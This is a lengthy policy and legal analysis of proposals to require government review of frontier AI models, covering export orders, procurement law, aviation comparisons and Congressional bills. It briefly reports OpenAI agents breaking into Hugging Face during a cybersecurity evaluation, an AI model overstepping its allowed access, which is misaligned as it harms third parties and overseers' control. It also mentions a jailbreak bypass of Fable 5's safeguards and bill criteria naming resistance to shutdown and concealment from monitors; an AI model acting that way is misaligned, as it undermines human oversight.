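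Opponents can object that a condition on one product may give the government control over everything its developer does. The James Madison Institute warns that a regulatory choke point will "inevitably become a tool of political power". The government has already moved toward such control. A presidential memorandum on national security, issued days after Executive Order 14409, tells defence and intelligence agencies to terminate contracts, where lawful, with companies that show a pattern of conduct inconsistent with its AI policies. Tillipman says this includes contracts on which those companies are only subcontractors.

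Contract terms can also reach AI developers that never sign a federal contract. The Energy Department's "unbiased AI" clause applies to subcontractors at every tier. Even without such a clause, a main contractor that could face liability for a false certification has good reason to demand the same promises from its AI supplier. The Institute for Law & AI suggests barring contractors from dealing with companies that ignore the conditions, a step it calls novel and aggressive but thinks would probably survive in court.

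The May letter from Americans for Responsible Innovation, which supports review, offers a partial safeguard against conflicts of interest. It recommends that an agency's reviewers step aside when the agency is in a lawsuit or contract dispute with the developer. But the letter would also choose whom to review by company size, covering developers that spend at least $100 million a year on computing for frontier training or have at least $500 million in annual AI revenue. The group argues that a threshold based on the model alone may soon be out of date, because a model's capabilities depend partly on the software and computing power around it. Coverage by company is harder to evade, but it also brings more of the developer's products under review.

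A narrower rule would apply only to a specified model and use, and the developer would keep its other contracts if that model failed review. Such a rule would protect the government's own systems, which is the best-supported reason for requiring review. But the developer could still release a different, unreviewed model to everyone else. Preventing that would require a company-wide rule or an export condition, and the government's interests as a customer cannot justify either.

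## The case for keeping review voluntary

Supporters of voluntary review want government testers to see powerful models early, but would not penalise a developer that declined the review or did badly in it. They expect developers to tell testers more when their answers cannot shut them out of a market. They also worry about how officials and large companies would use compulsory approval.

### Who opposes a link, and who opposed the June order

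The administration's stated policy is to keep review voluntary. On the day Trump signed Executive Order 14409, the White House science office wrote that overseeing all new models would have "chilling effects on free speech and innovation", as quoted in NewsBusters' *Sacks Sets Record Straight* (2026). David Sacks said officials intended the process for models with a marked jump in cyber ability, such as Mythos, and not for routine updates. He called the cut from 90 days to 30 a "game changer" because developers could take part without delaying a release.

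Sacks had helped to stop the earlier draft. *AI Governance by Phone Call* (Frazier and Rozenshtein, 2026) recounts that he phoned Trump on the morning of the planned signing in May, reportedly to warn that a voluntary system could turn into licensing. The leaked text already disclaimed any licensing requirement, though some news reports described the draft as mandatory. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, also lobbied against the draft, according to *Tech billionaires convinced Trump to back off an AI executive order* (Kahn, 2026). Yet Sacks defended the export order on Fable 5 as a last resort, so he accepts that the government may sometimes restrict a model after its release.

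The lobbying firm BGR Group wrote that some industry officials had wanted a window of only 14 days, and that fears of a mandatory system persisted after the executive order was signed. Free-market groups had similar doubts. Wayne Crews of the Competitive Enterprise Institute warned in *Trump EO on AI recognizes innovation imperative but leaves room for overreach* against turning collaboration into "an unofficial system of AI governance". In *Taxpayer Watchdog Responds to New AI Executive Order* (2026), the Taxpayers Protection Alliance welcomed the absence of an approval process like the one for new medicines, but questioned how voluntary the review would be.

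The International Center for Law and Economics, a think tank sceptical of much regulation, objects to export controls in particular. Its scholar Stout argues in *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026) that companies providing access to a model are often best placed to stop abuse, because they can see new accounts, payments and query patterns long before a regulator can.

Many critics of the June order are not arguing for voluntary review. Nearly 150 security leaders opposed the order in *An Open Letter on Transparent AI Cyber Protections* (Stamos and colleagues, 2026). Alex Stamos, a former security chief at Facebook, organised the letter. The signatories disagreed about whether to regulate AI at all, but they asked that any rules rest on scientific evaluation, come out of a democratic process, give developers time to fix problems and go no further than public safety requires. A review condition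 could in principle meet all of these requirements. Anthropic also protested against the order, but said the government should be able to block unsafe deployments through a process set by statute.

The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, makes the broader argument that restricting access to AI models raises the same free-speech problems as the export controls on encryption software that it fought in the 1990s. It would presumably oppose an export condition however carefully officials wrote it.

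### Why a penalty might make developers less open

Besides access to the model, testers need the developer's internal test results and the help of engineers who know where the model behaves oddly. The argument that penalties would reduce this help runs as follows:

1. The developer knows more about its model than testers can discover in a few weeks.
2. If a bad result carries no penalty, admitting a weakness costs the developer little. It may also get useful help, including classified knowledge of how attackers work.
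3. If a bad result can close a market, every admission has a price. Suppose that disclosing a flaw adds one percentage point to the chance of losing $10 billion in sales. The expected cost is $100 million.
4. The developer then has reason to hand over a polished version late, answer only what testers ask and avoid internal tests that might go badly.
5. The government completes more reviews but learns less from each one.

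The fourth step is the most worrying, because testers who can demand a company's records still cannot get results from tests it never ran. Anthropic keeps Fable 5 customers' data for 30 days so that it can investigate jailbreaks, a policy it says has put it at some disadvantage with customers. A rule that punished developers for every jailbreak they found would favour a competitor that found no jailbreaks because it kept no data.

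The third step depends on a penalty for bad results, so the argument applies mainly to conditions that require a model to pass review. A rule that only required developers to complete the review would have the same effect if officials could use the findings to justify an export order. The argument also offers no solution for a developer that refuses to share anything. An essay in Just Security calls the failure to make review mandatory the executive order's main flaw.

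### What developers did on voluntary terms

The five developers with CAISI agreements gave access when no rule required it for a contract or licence. Anthropic let American and British testers attack Fable 5's safeguards before release, also without such a requirement. So the government did not need a formal penalty to get the leading companies to take part, though we can't tell from this what they held back.

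Anthropic's response to the June order counts against the argument that penalties make developers less candid. On 30 June, it promised government testers more access and more help. However, it made these promises to officials who had just taken its best products off the market. Outsiders can measure only how much access a company gives testers, so they cannot tell whether it is also being less frank with them.

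Britain's experience shows how easily voluntary access can lapse. Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1 on 1 September without first giving it to the AI Security Institute. According to TNW's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*, this was the first time a developer had withheld a major model from the institute before launch, and Anthropic had not explained why. ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* notes that similar American organisations did get access.

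One possible explanation is that Anthropic had less to lose by disappointing a reviewer that did not control its largest market. But Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, lists as an open question whether the unpublished American framework stops developers from sharing models with foreign governments. If it does, Britain lost access because of American pressure, and the episode is poor evidence of how developers behave when they are free to choose.

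### Voluntary reporting in aviation

Aviation has a longer record of voluntary reporting. In December 1974 a TWA airliner hit a mountain in Virginia on its approach to Dulles airport, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier a United crew had narrowly escaped the same accident on the same approach, but the warning had not spread beyond United. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) then set up a reporting scheme, which pilots distrusted because the FAA could also suspend their licences. In 1976 NASA, which has no power to punish pilots, took over collecting the reports.

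NASA removes names from the reports it receives before sharing what it learns. A pilot who reports an unintended violation within ten days can usually avoid a fine or suspension, but the protection does not cover accidents, crimes or deliberate violations. The scheme has gathered more than two million reports. No one knows how many would have been filed without the protection, but pilots' distrust of the FAA's own scheme supports the idea that people admit mistakes more readily to someone who cannot punish them.

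Aviation's voluntary reporting is only loosely comparable to AI review. NASA can keep one pilot anonymous among hundreds of thousands, whereas a report about an unreleased frontier model almost identifies its developer. More importantly, voluntary reporting in aviation supplements compulsory certification, and an airline cannot carry passengers in a plane that the FAA has not certified.

Aircraft manufacturers can also mislead the regulators who certify their products. In a 2021 settlement, Boeing admitted that two of its pilots had deceived the FAA about flight-control software on the 737 MAX, though a jury later acquitted the only one to stand trial. The software contributed to two crashes that killed 346 people. A fuller account might have led the FAA to require more expensive pilot training, which would have made the aircraft harder to sell. Supporters of voluntary AI review predict that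 developers would withhold information for similar reasons if review were compulsory. After the crashes, however, Congress kept certification compulsory and strengthened manufacturers' duty to disclose.

The aviation example is therefore stronger evidence for protecting those who report problems than for making review optional. An AI rule could follow aviation on both points by requiring review and limiting the penalties for weaknesses that a developer discloses voluntarily.

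### Delay and regulatory capture

Regulatory capture occurs when an industry or its largest companies steer regulation to their own advantage. In February 2025, Vice President JD Vance suggested that AI companies asking for regulation might want to crush future competitors, according to Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment*. Sacks later accused Anthropic of a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" that harmed startups. Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark called the attack "perplexing", according to The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*. Sacks was still making the charge in August 2026, when Fortune (2026) reported his criticism of Dario Amodei.

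Mandatory review could favor large developers even if nobody intends it to. A developer under review has to supply engineers, computing power and secure handling of its model, and these costs do not shrink in proportion to its revenue. A month's delay also hurts a company with one product more than a company with ten, and queues for review would make this worse. Frazier and Rozenshtein question whether CAISI could handle six models at once, citing Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, who pointed to a three-month span in which developers released that many. Stout expects a ban on open-weight models to give a few American companies a legally protected "moat".

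For most startups, though, the burden would be small. They build products on other companies' models, and a rule limited to covered frontier models would apply only to developers whose models have exceptional cyber capabilities, nearly all of which are rich companies. The objection is stronger for smaller developers close behind the leaders, and it would also be stronger if the threshold stayed fixed while ordinary models improved past it.

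Companies can capture voluntary review too. The administration worked out its framework privately with the leading companies, so smaller competitors that haven't seen the terms cannot comment on them. Some companies have a commercial interest in review and others in blocking it, and Meta stood to gain from stopping the May draft.

### Defenders' access to tools

A model that finds flaws in software helps whoever is using it, including the people who maintain the software. In *Mythos and Fable can make us all safer*, Mozilla's chief technology officer, Raffi Krikorian, writes that the Firefox browser team fixed 271 bugs found through early access to Mythos Preview, all in a single release. By late May, he writes, Anthropic had separately disclosed 1,596 bugs across 281 open-source projects.

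The June order interrupted such work. Its ban on foreign users covered cyber defenders from international partners, according to Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026). The open letter's signers argued that attackers lost much less because other models, some of them Chinese, could do the same task.

They also feared a lasting effect on how companies build models. Writing secure code requires judging whether code is insecure, so a developer cannot easily remove a model's dangerous ability without weakening the useful one. Katie Moussouris, the head of Luta Security, read Amazon's findings and wrote that any fix would make the model less useful to defenders. In Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026), experts warned that developers afraid of punishment might strip out abilities that defenders already rely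 on. Anthropic's new classifier partly supported this fear, since it also refused harmless coding requests more often.

Krikorian's own figures complicate the case for immediate, general access. Maintainers had patched only 97 of the 1,596 disclosed bugs, about 6 per cent, and he says the real shortage is the capacity to sort and fix them. While a bug remains unpatched, an attacker with a similar model may find it too. The executive order describes a short review during which trusted partners already have the model, which could give maintainers a head start. Defenders' losses are a strong argument against suddenly withdrawing a released model or leaving a review open-ended, but a weaker one against a fixed 30-day wait, provided the partners include the small projects that most need help.

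### Approval as a bargaining chip

An official who can withhold approval can ask for something in exchange for granting it. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) asked whether the government might use even voluntary early access to "leverage concessions" from developers. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* describes hypothetical cases in which officials secretly demand changes to a model's output on politics, or approve one company's release while holding back a competitor's. Because early access is valuable, officials could also show favoritism in choosing the trusted partners who receive it. In the center's example, an administration gives a new model to one party's national committee before an election and denies it to the other.

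These abuses are hypothetical. No published document records an unrelated concession in exchange for a model's release, although the framework's secrecy would make one hard to detect. Both warnings also concern the process that the government calls voluntary. Removing the formal penalty would not end the danger if officials kept their discretion over partners and exports. Published criteria and written reasons for decisions would reduce it more, whether or not review is voluntary.

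### Whether developers can really refuse

Critics reply that American developers already face coercion. The Center for American Progress calls the export order "an implicit threat for all future frontier AI models" and notes that OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 two weeks later at the government's request. Sam Altman announced the limited launch as "bad news". *The Mythos Moment and the Reordering of AI Governance*, from the conservative-leaning American Enterprise Institute, similarly describes "an ad hoc licensing regime". If developers take part because they fear an export order, a condition with published terms might be fairer to them than a hidden one.

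Supporters of voluntary review can reasonably point out that the order did not punish a refusal to be tested, since Anthropic had cooperated with testers before it released Fable 5 and Commerce acted after a report of a jailbreak. They can also argue that the abuse of an emergency power is a reason to restrain that power, which attaching further penalties to review would not do. Krikorian asks for a stated threshold, a written reason, a way to contest the decision and independent checks. To keep developers candid, the government could also promise not to base an export order on information they volunteer, except in an acute emergency.

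Without such limits, the candour argument does not fit the system the United States had after 12 June. A developer whose tests went badly knew that Commerce could cut off its foreign users the same evening. In July Fortune (2026) cited a Financial Times report that officials and leading developers were working on voluntary cybersecurity standards. Only a developer that met them could reasonably expect the government not to object to a release, so for a company with many foreign customers, the standards would come close to being a condition on exports.

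## The case for leaving the decision to Congress

Some critics of the 2026 process accept that frontier models may need binding review, but object to basing it on purchasing and export powers. Congress wrote the purchasing laws to help agencies buy economically, and the export laws to keep sensitive goods and technology from adversaries. Neither set of laws contains a test for whether a company may release an AI model to the public. These critics want Congress to write one, though they disagree about what it should be.

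### Licensing without a licensing law

Adam Conner, who runs technology policy at the Center for American Progress, argues that the Trump administration built a licensing system through a series of steps, none of which would have created one alone. It cut off Anthropic's models with an export order, asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 before clearing the full launch, and then refused to publish its framework for covered models. By then, officials were deciding what standards a model had to meet, who got it early and when the public could have it, although Congress had not explicitly given them any of those decisions.

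The label fits only partly, because a licensing law would make it an offence to release a model without approval, and no published rule did so. Commerce restricted Fable 5 after its release, and nobody knows what would have happened if OpenAI had refused the government's request. But the informality creates a problem, because OpenAI's agreement left no formal decision for a judge to review, whereas Anthropic could have tried to challenge the order it received in court. In October Conner pointed out that outsiders still did not know which models the framework covered or who had access to it.

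Conner concedes that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done the same. He wants Congress to give the executive branch a temporary power to restrict a model, with mandatory disclosure, access to the courts and perhaps a way for Congress to override the decision. These limits would apply whatever legal authority officials relied on, so they would also cover an export order. An override would be hard to use because, under the Supreme Court's 1983 ruling in *INS v. Chadha*, Congress can reverse an executive decision only by passing a law, which the president can veto.

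Alan Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, calls the legal basis of the June order plausible but objects that the order was "standardless". The export regulations set out how Commerce could impose a licence requirement on one company, but not how dangerous a model had to be or what would make it safe enough to return. It was also uncertain whether the power covered foreign remote use, which the House had voted to bring under export controls in January by passing the Remote Access Security Act. Rozenshtein leaves open whether the United States should license frontier models at all, but argues that Congress must set "meaningful standards and a defined process" before the government switches them on and off.

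### Amodei's changing proposals

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, asked for a law days before the export order. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he compared frontier models to aircraft, which can kill many people if someone designs or operates them badly. Under his proposal, a qualified third party would have to test every model above a computing threshold for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated AI research that could accelerate the other three. The tester could be a government agency or a private organisation that the government authorises and inspects. Officials could block a model that posed "unacceptable risks" in these areas, subject to protections against political favouritism and arbitrary decisions.

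Anthropic earlier asked for lighter measures, such as transparency laws and export controls on chips. Amodei says that in 2023 and 2024 nobody knew what form the dangers would take, so a detailed statute might have imposed pointless paperwork and missed the real risks. He thinks Claude Mythos Preview settled the matter by showing that models could threaten critical infrastructure. The earlier worry is still a reason not to put too much technical detail into a statute, because Congress is slow to correct its mistakes.

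The draft bill that Anthropic later circulated in Congress, which Politico published on 16 October, was narrower than the June essay. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, published by The Next Web that month, reported that the government could have blocked a model only by showing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. Evaluators would not have needed a licence. Safety advocates called the draft weaker than the main bill already before Congress. It would also have overridden some state laws, in wording that Anthropic admitted was "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite.

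Under the October draft, the government could not have stopped the release of a model that failed a safety test, and so posed an "unacceptable" risk, but did not make a catastrophe imminent. Anthropic had lost two products to an official order four months earlier, so it had an interest in making the next order harder to issue.

Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) turned to what happens inside the companies. It was published on 30 November, according to Lotz (2026) in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, and proposed five principles for legislation. *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists them as risk assessments, outside testing and audits, evaluators who work inside a company with employee-like access, a speed limit on AI that improves itself, and pacing the frontier. The government could block risky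 training. The speed limit would make a developer wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Anthropic already applies a 14-day version to itself, as Parekh (2026) notes in *AI*.

These proposals show a limit of purchasing and export conditions that matters even to people who trust the president. Both conditions apply only when a developer wants to sell or share something. If a developer kept its strongest model in-house and used it to build the next one, the government would have no sale to refuse. Models can also be dangerous before release. In July, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a cybersecurity evaluation. Kelley (2026) reported in *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act* that Rep. Suhas Subramanyam then sought new statutory language on containing models. A federal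 contract could include terms on internal use, but they would bind only companies that wanted the contract.

### What the bills would do

The main proposal in the U.S. House of Representatives, the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), has sponsors from both parties, led by Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan. The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), from Democrat Ted Lieu and Republican Nathaniel Moran, deals with models that have already caused trouble. Both date from July. The assessment rules in the defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2026 are already law, but they cover only the Pentagon's own use of AI.

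| | FRONTIER Act | AI Kill Switch Act | Defence act for 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status in early December 2026 | Not enacted; referred to House committees | Not enacted; referred to committee | In force; assessment framework due by June 2027 |
| Models covered | Those trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, with extra duties for the biggest developers | Systems that took over $100 million of computing to develop, run by companies earning at least $500 million a year from them | AI models the Pentagon uses |
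| Who tests | Private verifiers with a Commerce Department licence assess the biggest developers at least every six months | Nobody; the bill has no testing requirement | The Pentagon |
| Who may block release | The commerce secretary, who can also restrict training and internal use | The homeland security secretary can shut a model down after an incident, but cannot stop a release in advance | Nobody, though the Pentagon can decline to use the model |
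| Standard | An imminent risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from one incident | At least 10 deaths or $100 million in damage, loss of control, resisting shutdown, or concealment from monitors | The Pentagon's assessment framework |
| When a court can step in | After a final order, which can take up to 45 days | At once, but the order stays in force meanwhile | There is no release order to challenge |
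| Contracts or exports | Uses neither | Uses neither | Uses contracts to apply security practices |

None of these measures requires a government test before a model's public release. The FRONTIER Act comes closest, by requiring developers to publish a report on each new frontier model, including the results of their own risk assessments, no later than the model's release. The licensed verifiers would judge how well a company manages risk but would not approve individual models. Their benchmark is whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. Two competent verifiers could easily disagree about that, since the risk might be a small chance of thousands of deaths.

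A 2025 Senate bill comes much closer to compulsory pre-release review. According to Legisletter's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, developers of models above the same computing threshold would have to join an Energy Department testing programme and hand over code, training data and model weights on request. The bill's text on congress.wiki would bar developers from deploying a model without complying and set a fine of at least $1 million a day for violations. The ban depends on whether the developer takes part, so a poor test result would not by itself block the release.

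Under the FRONTIER Act, the commerce secretary could issue a provisional order on a preliminary finding of imminent catastrophic risk. The secretary would have to give the developer notice and a chance to fix the problem, unless the danger was too urgent. The developer could ask for a hearing within ten days. The secretary would then have to decide the matter within 30 days of that request, disclose the information behind the order and bear the burden of justifying it. A final order would last 90 days, and the secretary could renew it only on a new finding.

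Under these rules, Commerce could still have cut off only foreign users in the Fable 5 dispute, because an emergency order may apply to particular categories of people. But it would have had to describe the danger, state the conditions for lifting the order and send Congress a copy within three days. The four House members who wrote to Howard Lutnick in June had to ask for much of this information.

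The bill would have done less for Anthropic in court. Commerce lifted its controls after 18 days, and a provisional order that ended that quickly would never have faced ordinary judicial review. The bill's exception for claims that the law or the secretary's powers under it are unconstitutional would not obviously help a developer who argues that officials misread the evidence. Anthropic's October draft would have required proof in court before an order took effect. The public would have borne the risk of a dangerous model while the judge considered the evidence, whereas under the FRONTIER Act the developer bears the harm from a mistaken order. The 72-hour emergency order that Americans for Responsible Innovation proposed, which only a court could extend, is a compromise between the two approaches.

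The AI Kill Switch Act would probably not have applied to the Fable 5 bypass. Its definition of an incident excludes red-teaming and other structured testing, and Amazon's researchers had found a weakness without causing any known harm. For incidents that do qualify, the act would require the response to be proportionate to the danger. A company would have 48 hours to ask for reconsideration, and the department would have five days to answer. No answer would count as a refusal. Unlike the FRONTIER Act, the AI Kill Switch Act sets no expiry date for orders.

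### Whether a new law would close the old routes

A statute would settle little if officials could avoid its limits by calling the same restriction an export control. The FRONTIER Act addresses this with an emergency procedure that the sponsors' account, the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), describes as the only way any federal official could restrict a frontier model because of imminent catastrophic risk. The text names the president among those officials and covers "conditioning" a model's deployment as well as suspending it. If officials bypassed the procedure, their action would be unenforceable and the developer could sue.

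The clause would rule out an export condition whose stated reason was imminent catastrophic risk, but officials could give another reason. Lutnick's June letter cited the danger that an adversary's military might use the technology for intelligence, which need not involve an imminent catastrophe. The clause applies when catastrophic risk is a "substantial part" of the reason, so lawyers would argue about motive. It would also leave an agency fairly free to require tests of software for its own use, because declining to buy a model does not necessarily restrict its release. A legislator who wanted to end purchasing and export conditions altogether would need broader language.

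### What only a statute can supply

Congress can authorise a review requirement directly, so the requirement would not rest on stretching a law written for another purpose. It can also publish the criteria in advance. The FRONTIER Act lists the harms that count as catastrophic, which lets a developer check its model against them before committing to a release date. Even so, precise criteria are hard to write. Under the bill, help in making a cyber weapon counts only if it is "not publicly available", but a separate exclusion for information that is already public does not cover information that comes only from other AI models. Anthropic's main defence in June was that competing models could do the same thing, and the bill does not make clear how much that would matter.

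Deadlines and appeal rights bind officials more firmly when Congress writes them into law. The Commerce Department could promise in a policy document to decide within 14 days and withdraw the promise a week later. Under the FRONTIER Act, the secretary would have 14 days to answer a request to lift an order. Congress can also direct a particular court to hear these disputes quickly.

Pre-release review needs funding as much as legal authority. The Institute for Security and Technology observed that the mandatory CAISI evaluation OpenAI proposed in June would be effective only to the extent that CAISI had the staff and tools to keep up with releases. Congress could appropriate the money or charge developers. The FRONTIER Act leaves the biggest developers to hire their own verifiers, and its fees on developers would pay only for running a registry.

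A statute also survives a change of president. Trump revoked Joe Biden's 2023 order on AI, and his administration rescinded the Biden rule on exporting model weights, both without a vote in Congress. But a statute can also keep a bad threshold in place. The FRONTIER Act would let Commerce raise its computing threshold by regulation but not lower it. If developers learned to build equally dangerous models with less computing power, the law would not cover those models until Congress amended it.

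A statute would not remove politics either. The FRONTIER Act would let the commerce secretary, the official who restricted Fable 5, make emergency decisions with advice from an under secretary whom the secretary appoints. An administration that wanted to favour one developer could decline to act against it. Acting against a rival would be harder, because the secretary would need written findings and would eventually have to defend a final order in court.

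### The cost of waiting

Defenders of agency action can quote Amodei, who wrote in June that AI could be transformed in the several years Congress may take to pass a law. The record of 2026 supports him. Lieu said in August that the kill switch bill had to pass that year (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, *‘AI Kill Switch’ bill needs to be passed this year*, 2026). *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that none of the 11 had reached the House floor by mid-September. *No AI regulation until next year* (Mark, 2026) reports that Brett Guthrie, who chairs the House Energy and Commerce Committee, would not say when the committee would vote on a bipartisan AI guardrails bill, and said the vote might not come until 2027.

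Bills that have not passed when the current Congress ends in early January will lapse, and their sponsors will have to reintroduce them. Democrats will then control both houses, while Trump will keep his veto. A new law would also take time to carry out. Under the FRONTIER Act, Commerce would have 180 days to write the rules for licensing verifiers, and the biggest developers would have up to a year after the first suitable licence to hire a verifier. Even if the bill passed early in 2027, that duty might not take effect until the second half of 2028, although the emergency powers would be available at once. The Institute for Security and Technology cites a discouraging precedent in the law on reporting cyber incidents. Four years after Congress passed it, the government had not settled which incidents companies must report.

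There is a good case for acting before Congress does, but it doesn't justify every use of purchasing and export powers. Commerce showed in June that it could act against a released model within hours, so an emergency does not require a permanent review condition. Congress can also move faster when it attaches a provision to the annual defence authorisation act, which is how the Pentagon's assessment rules became law. If an agency adopts a review condition before Congress acts, it could set an expiry date, so that officials would have to justify the condition again if there were still no legislation.

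## Can the president require review through purchasing rules?

Without a new law, a president who wanted to require review in federal contracts would have to rely mainly on the Procurement Act. The Act gives good support for testing the models that agencies buy, less for requirements that extend to a developer's other products, and the least for a rule that would delay public releases. No president has issued such an order for AI, so the evidence comes from court cases about earlier orders that used federal contracts to influence prices, strikes, vaccination and wages.

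### The Procurement Act and the nexus test

The Act's statement of purpose, 40 U.S.C. 101, describes "an economical and efficient system" for buying property and services. Under 40 U.S.C. 121(a), the president may set whatever purchasing policies he or she "considers necessary to carry out this subtitle". The subtitle is the part of the code that contains the Act, and a president's policies may not conflict with it. These provisions do not specify how closely an order must relate to the government's own purchases.

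The leading case is a lawsuit that labour unions brought against President Carter's 1978 anti-inflation programme. Carter set voluntary limits on wage and price increases for the whole economy and told agencies to enforce them through contracts. A company with a federal contract worth more than $5 million had to certify that it was keeping to the limits. If it broke them, it could lose the contract and its eligibility for future ones, although officials could make exceptions, for example where national security depended on the product. Officials expected the programme to cover about $50 billion of federal purchases, roughly two-thirds of the total.

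In *American Federation of Labor and Congress of Industrial Organizations v. Kahn* (1979), the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, upheld the order over three dissents. The court found a "sufficiently close nexus", or connection, between the order and the Act's goals of economy and efficiency, which it read to include the price, quality, suitability and availability of what the government buys. The majority reasoned that price limits would lower the cost of negotiated contracts and that slower inflation would make later purchases cheaper. Some low bidders would lose contracts, but the court accepted the president's view that the savings would outweigh that cost. It also warned that its ruling did not "write a blank check for the President".

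Two parts of *Kahn* would help a president who wanted AI review. Carter's limits applied to a company's prices generally, including those private customers paid, so the court let a purchasing order influence business that didn't involve the government. The unions also pointed to a law in which Congress said it was not authorising mandatory wage and price controls, but the court replied that a contract condition was not mandatory in that sense, because nobody has a right to a federal contract. On that reasoning, a review condition could stand alongside the disclaimer of mandatory licensing in Executive Order 14409, which a president could amend in any case.

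A requirement's connection to economy and efficiency can still be too remote. In *Liberty Mutual v. Friedman* (1981), the Labor Department had tried to apply affirmative action rules to insurers because they sold workers' compensation cover to federal contractors. The Fourth Circuit used a test much like the one in *Kahn*, asking whether the requirement was "reasonably related" to those goals. It ruled against the department because nobody had shown that the insurers' hiring affected what the government paid.

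### When another statute conflicts

An order that serves economy and efficiency may still fail if it conflicts with another law. In 1995 President Clinton barred agencies from contracting with employers that permanently replaced workers during a lawful strike. A filibuster had blocked a bill on the subject the year before, as *Permanent Replacements, Presidential Power* recounts. The Justice Department defended the order, arguing that every court to consider the question had found the president's purchasing authority broad. It also said it knew of no provision in the Procurement Act that the order contradicted.

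In *Chamber of Commerce of the United States v. Reich* (1996), the D.C. Circuit held that the order conflicted with a law outside that Act, the federal labour law that left employers free to hire permanent replacements. The government asked for a rehearing. In the opinion refusing it, which FindLaw reproduces, the judges observed that a power to override other statutes would imply a much narrower idea of purchasing policy. That narrower reading would have put Carter's price limits in doubt.

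The D.C. Circuit (2003) later upheld an order from President George W. Bush that made contractors post notices about workers' rights over union dues, but it rejected the government's suggestion that contract conditions should be judged more leniently because companies can do business elsewhere. If the government uses a contract to regulate rather than just to manage its own purchases, labour law applies in full.

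Developers have no equivalent of that labour law, because no federal statute in force gives them a right to release a model without review. Under *Reich*, a bill that Congress has failed to pass does not create a conflict by itself. The FRONTIER Act would change this, because its exclusive emergency procedure also covers conditions on a model's deployment. A purchasing order meant to prevent an imminent catastrophe would then fail much as Clinton's did. Even if the president has the power to order a review requirement, existing competition rules limit how agencies can write it.

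### The vaccine and minimum wage orders

President Biden tested the Act's limits twice in 2021. In April he ordered agencies to require a minimum wage of $15 an hour for people working on or in connection with federal contracts. In September he issued an order that led to a Covid-19 vaccine mandate for contractors' employees. The mandate covered people who worked on or in connection with a contract and anyone who shared a workplace with them, according to an Eleventh Circuit opinion published by FindLaw. Both orders went before several regional appeals courts, whose rulings bind federal trial courts only in their own regions.

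| Court and year | Order | Ruling | Later history |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sixth Circuit, 2022 | Vaccines | Against the president | Stands |
| Eleventh Circuit, 2022 | Vaccines | Against the president | Stands |
| Fifth Circuit, 2022 | Vaccines | Against the president | Stands |
| Ninth Circuit, 2023 | Vaccines | For the president | The court vacated it in December 2023 |
| Tenth Circuit, 2024 | Minimum wage | For the president | Stands |
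| Ninth Circuit, 2024 | Minimum wage | Against the president | The Labor Department asked the court to vacate it in March 2025 |
| Fifth Circuit, 2025 | Minimum wage | For the president | The court vacated it in March 2025 |

Vacating a ruling cancels its legal force. Courts usually vacated these rulings because a president had withdrawn the order, which left no dispute to resolve. The vacated rulings were therefore not reversed on appeal, and their reasoning may still persuade other judges.

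The Eleventh Circuit read the Act narrowly. Morrison Foerster's *Eleventh Circuit Narrows Scope of Nationwide Preliminary Injunction of Contractor Vax Mandate* quotes its view that the president may direct officials "as they carry out its specific provisions", which mostly deal with how agencies buy. The court accepted that agencies can set contract specifications and terms, but did not think Congress had thereby granted a general power to require vaccination, according to a passage quoted in Schwabe's *Eleventh Circuit Declares Federal Contractor COVID-19 Mandate Beyond President’s Authority*. The Sixth Circuit likewise held that the Act's statement of purpose, which contains the phrase "economical and efficient", gives the president no authority of its own. On this view, the phrase describes the purpose of the Act's other provisions, and a president cannot enforce it directly against contractors.

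The Ninth Circuit has ruled both for and against contractor mandates. In April 2023 it became the only appeals court to uphold the vaccine mandate, using the nexus test, but Biden rescinded the order in May. *Kristin Mayes v. Joseph Biden* records that the court then vacated its opinion. In November 2024, in *Nebraska v. Su*, a divided panel ruled against the minimum wage order. Arnold & Porter's *Federal Contractors Face New Compliance Risks, Litigation Possibilities Under DEI Executive Order* (2026) explains that, under this ruling, a president may use the Act only to carry out one of its "operative" provisions.

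The Tenth Circuit took the broad view in a case brought by companies that ran river trips on federal land. It described the wage order as a management decision about the terms on which the government would do business. In *State of Texas v. Trump* (2025), the Fifth Circuit also upheld the wage order. It rejected the narrow reading because Congress let the president carry out "this subtitle", which includes the statement of purpose. The judges declined to decide whether higher wages would save money, which they regarded as a policy question. President Trump revoked the wage order in March 2025, and two weeks later the Fifth Circuit cancelled both its own ruling and the trial court's in *Order Vacating Opinion Texas v. Biden* (2025).

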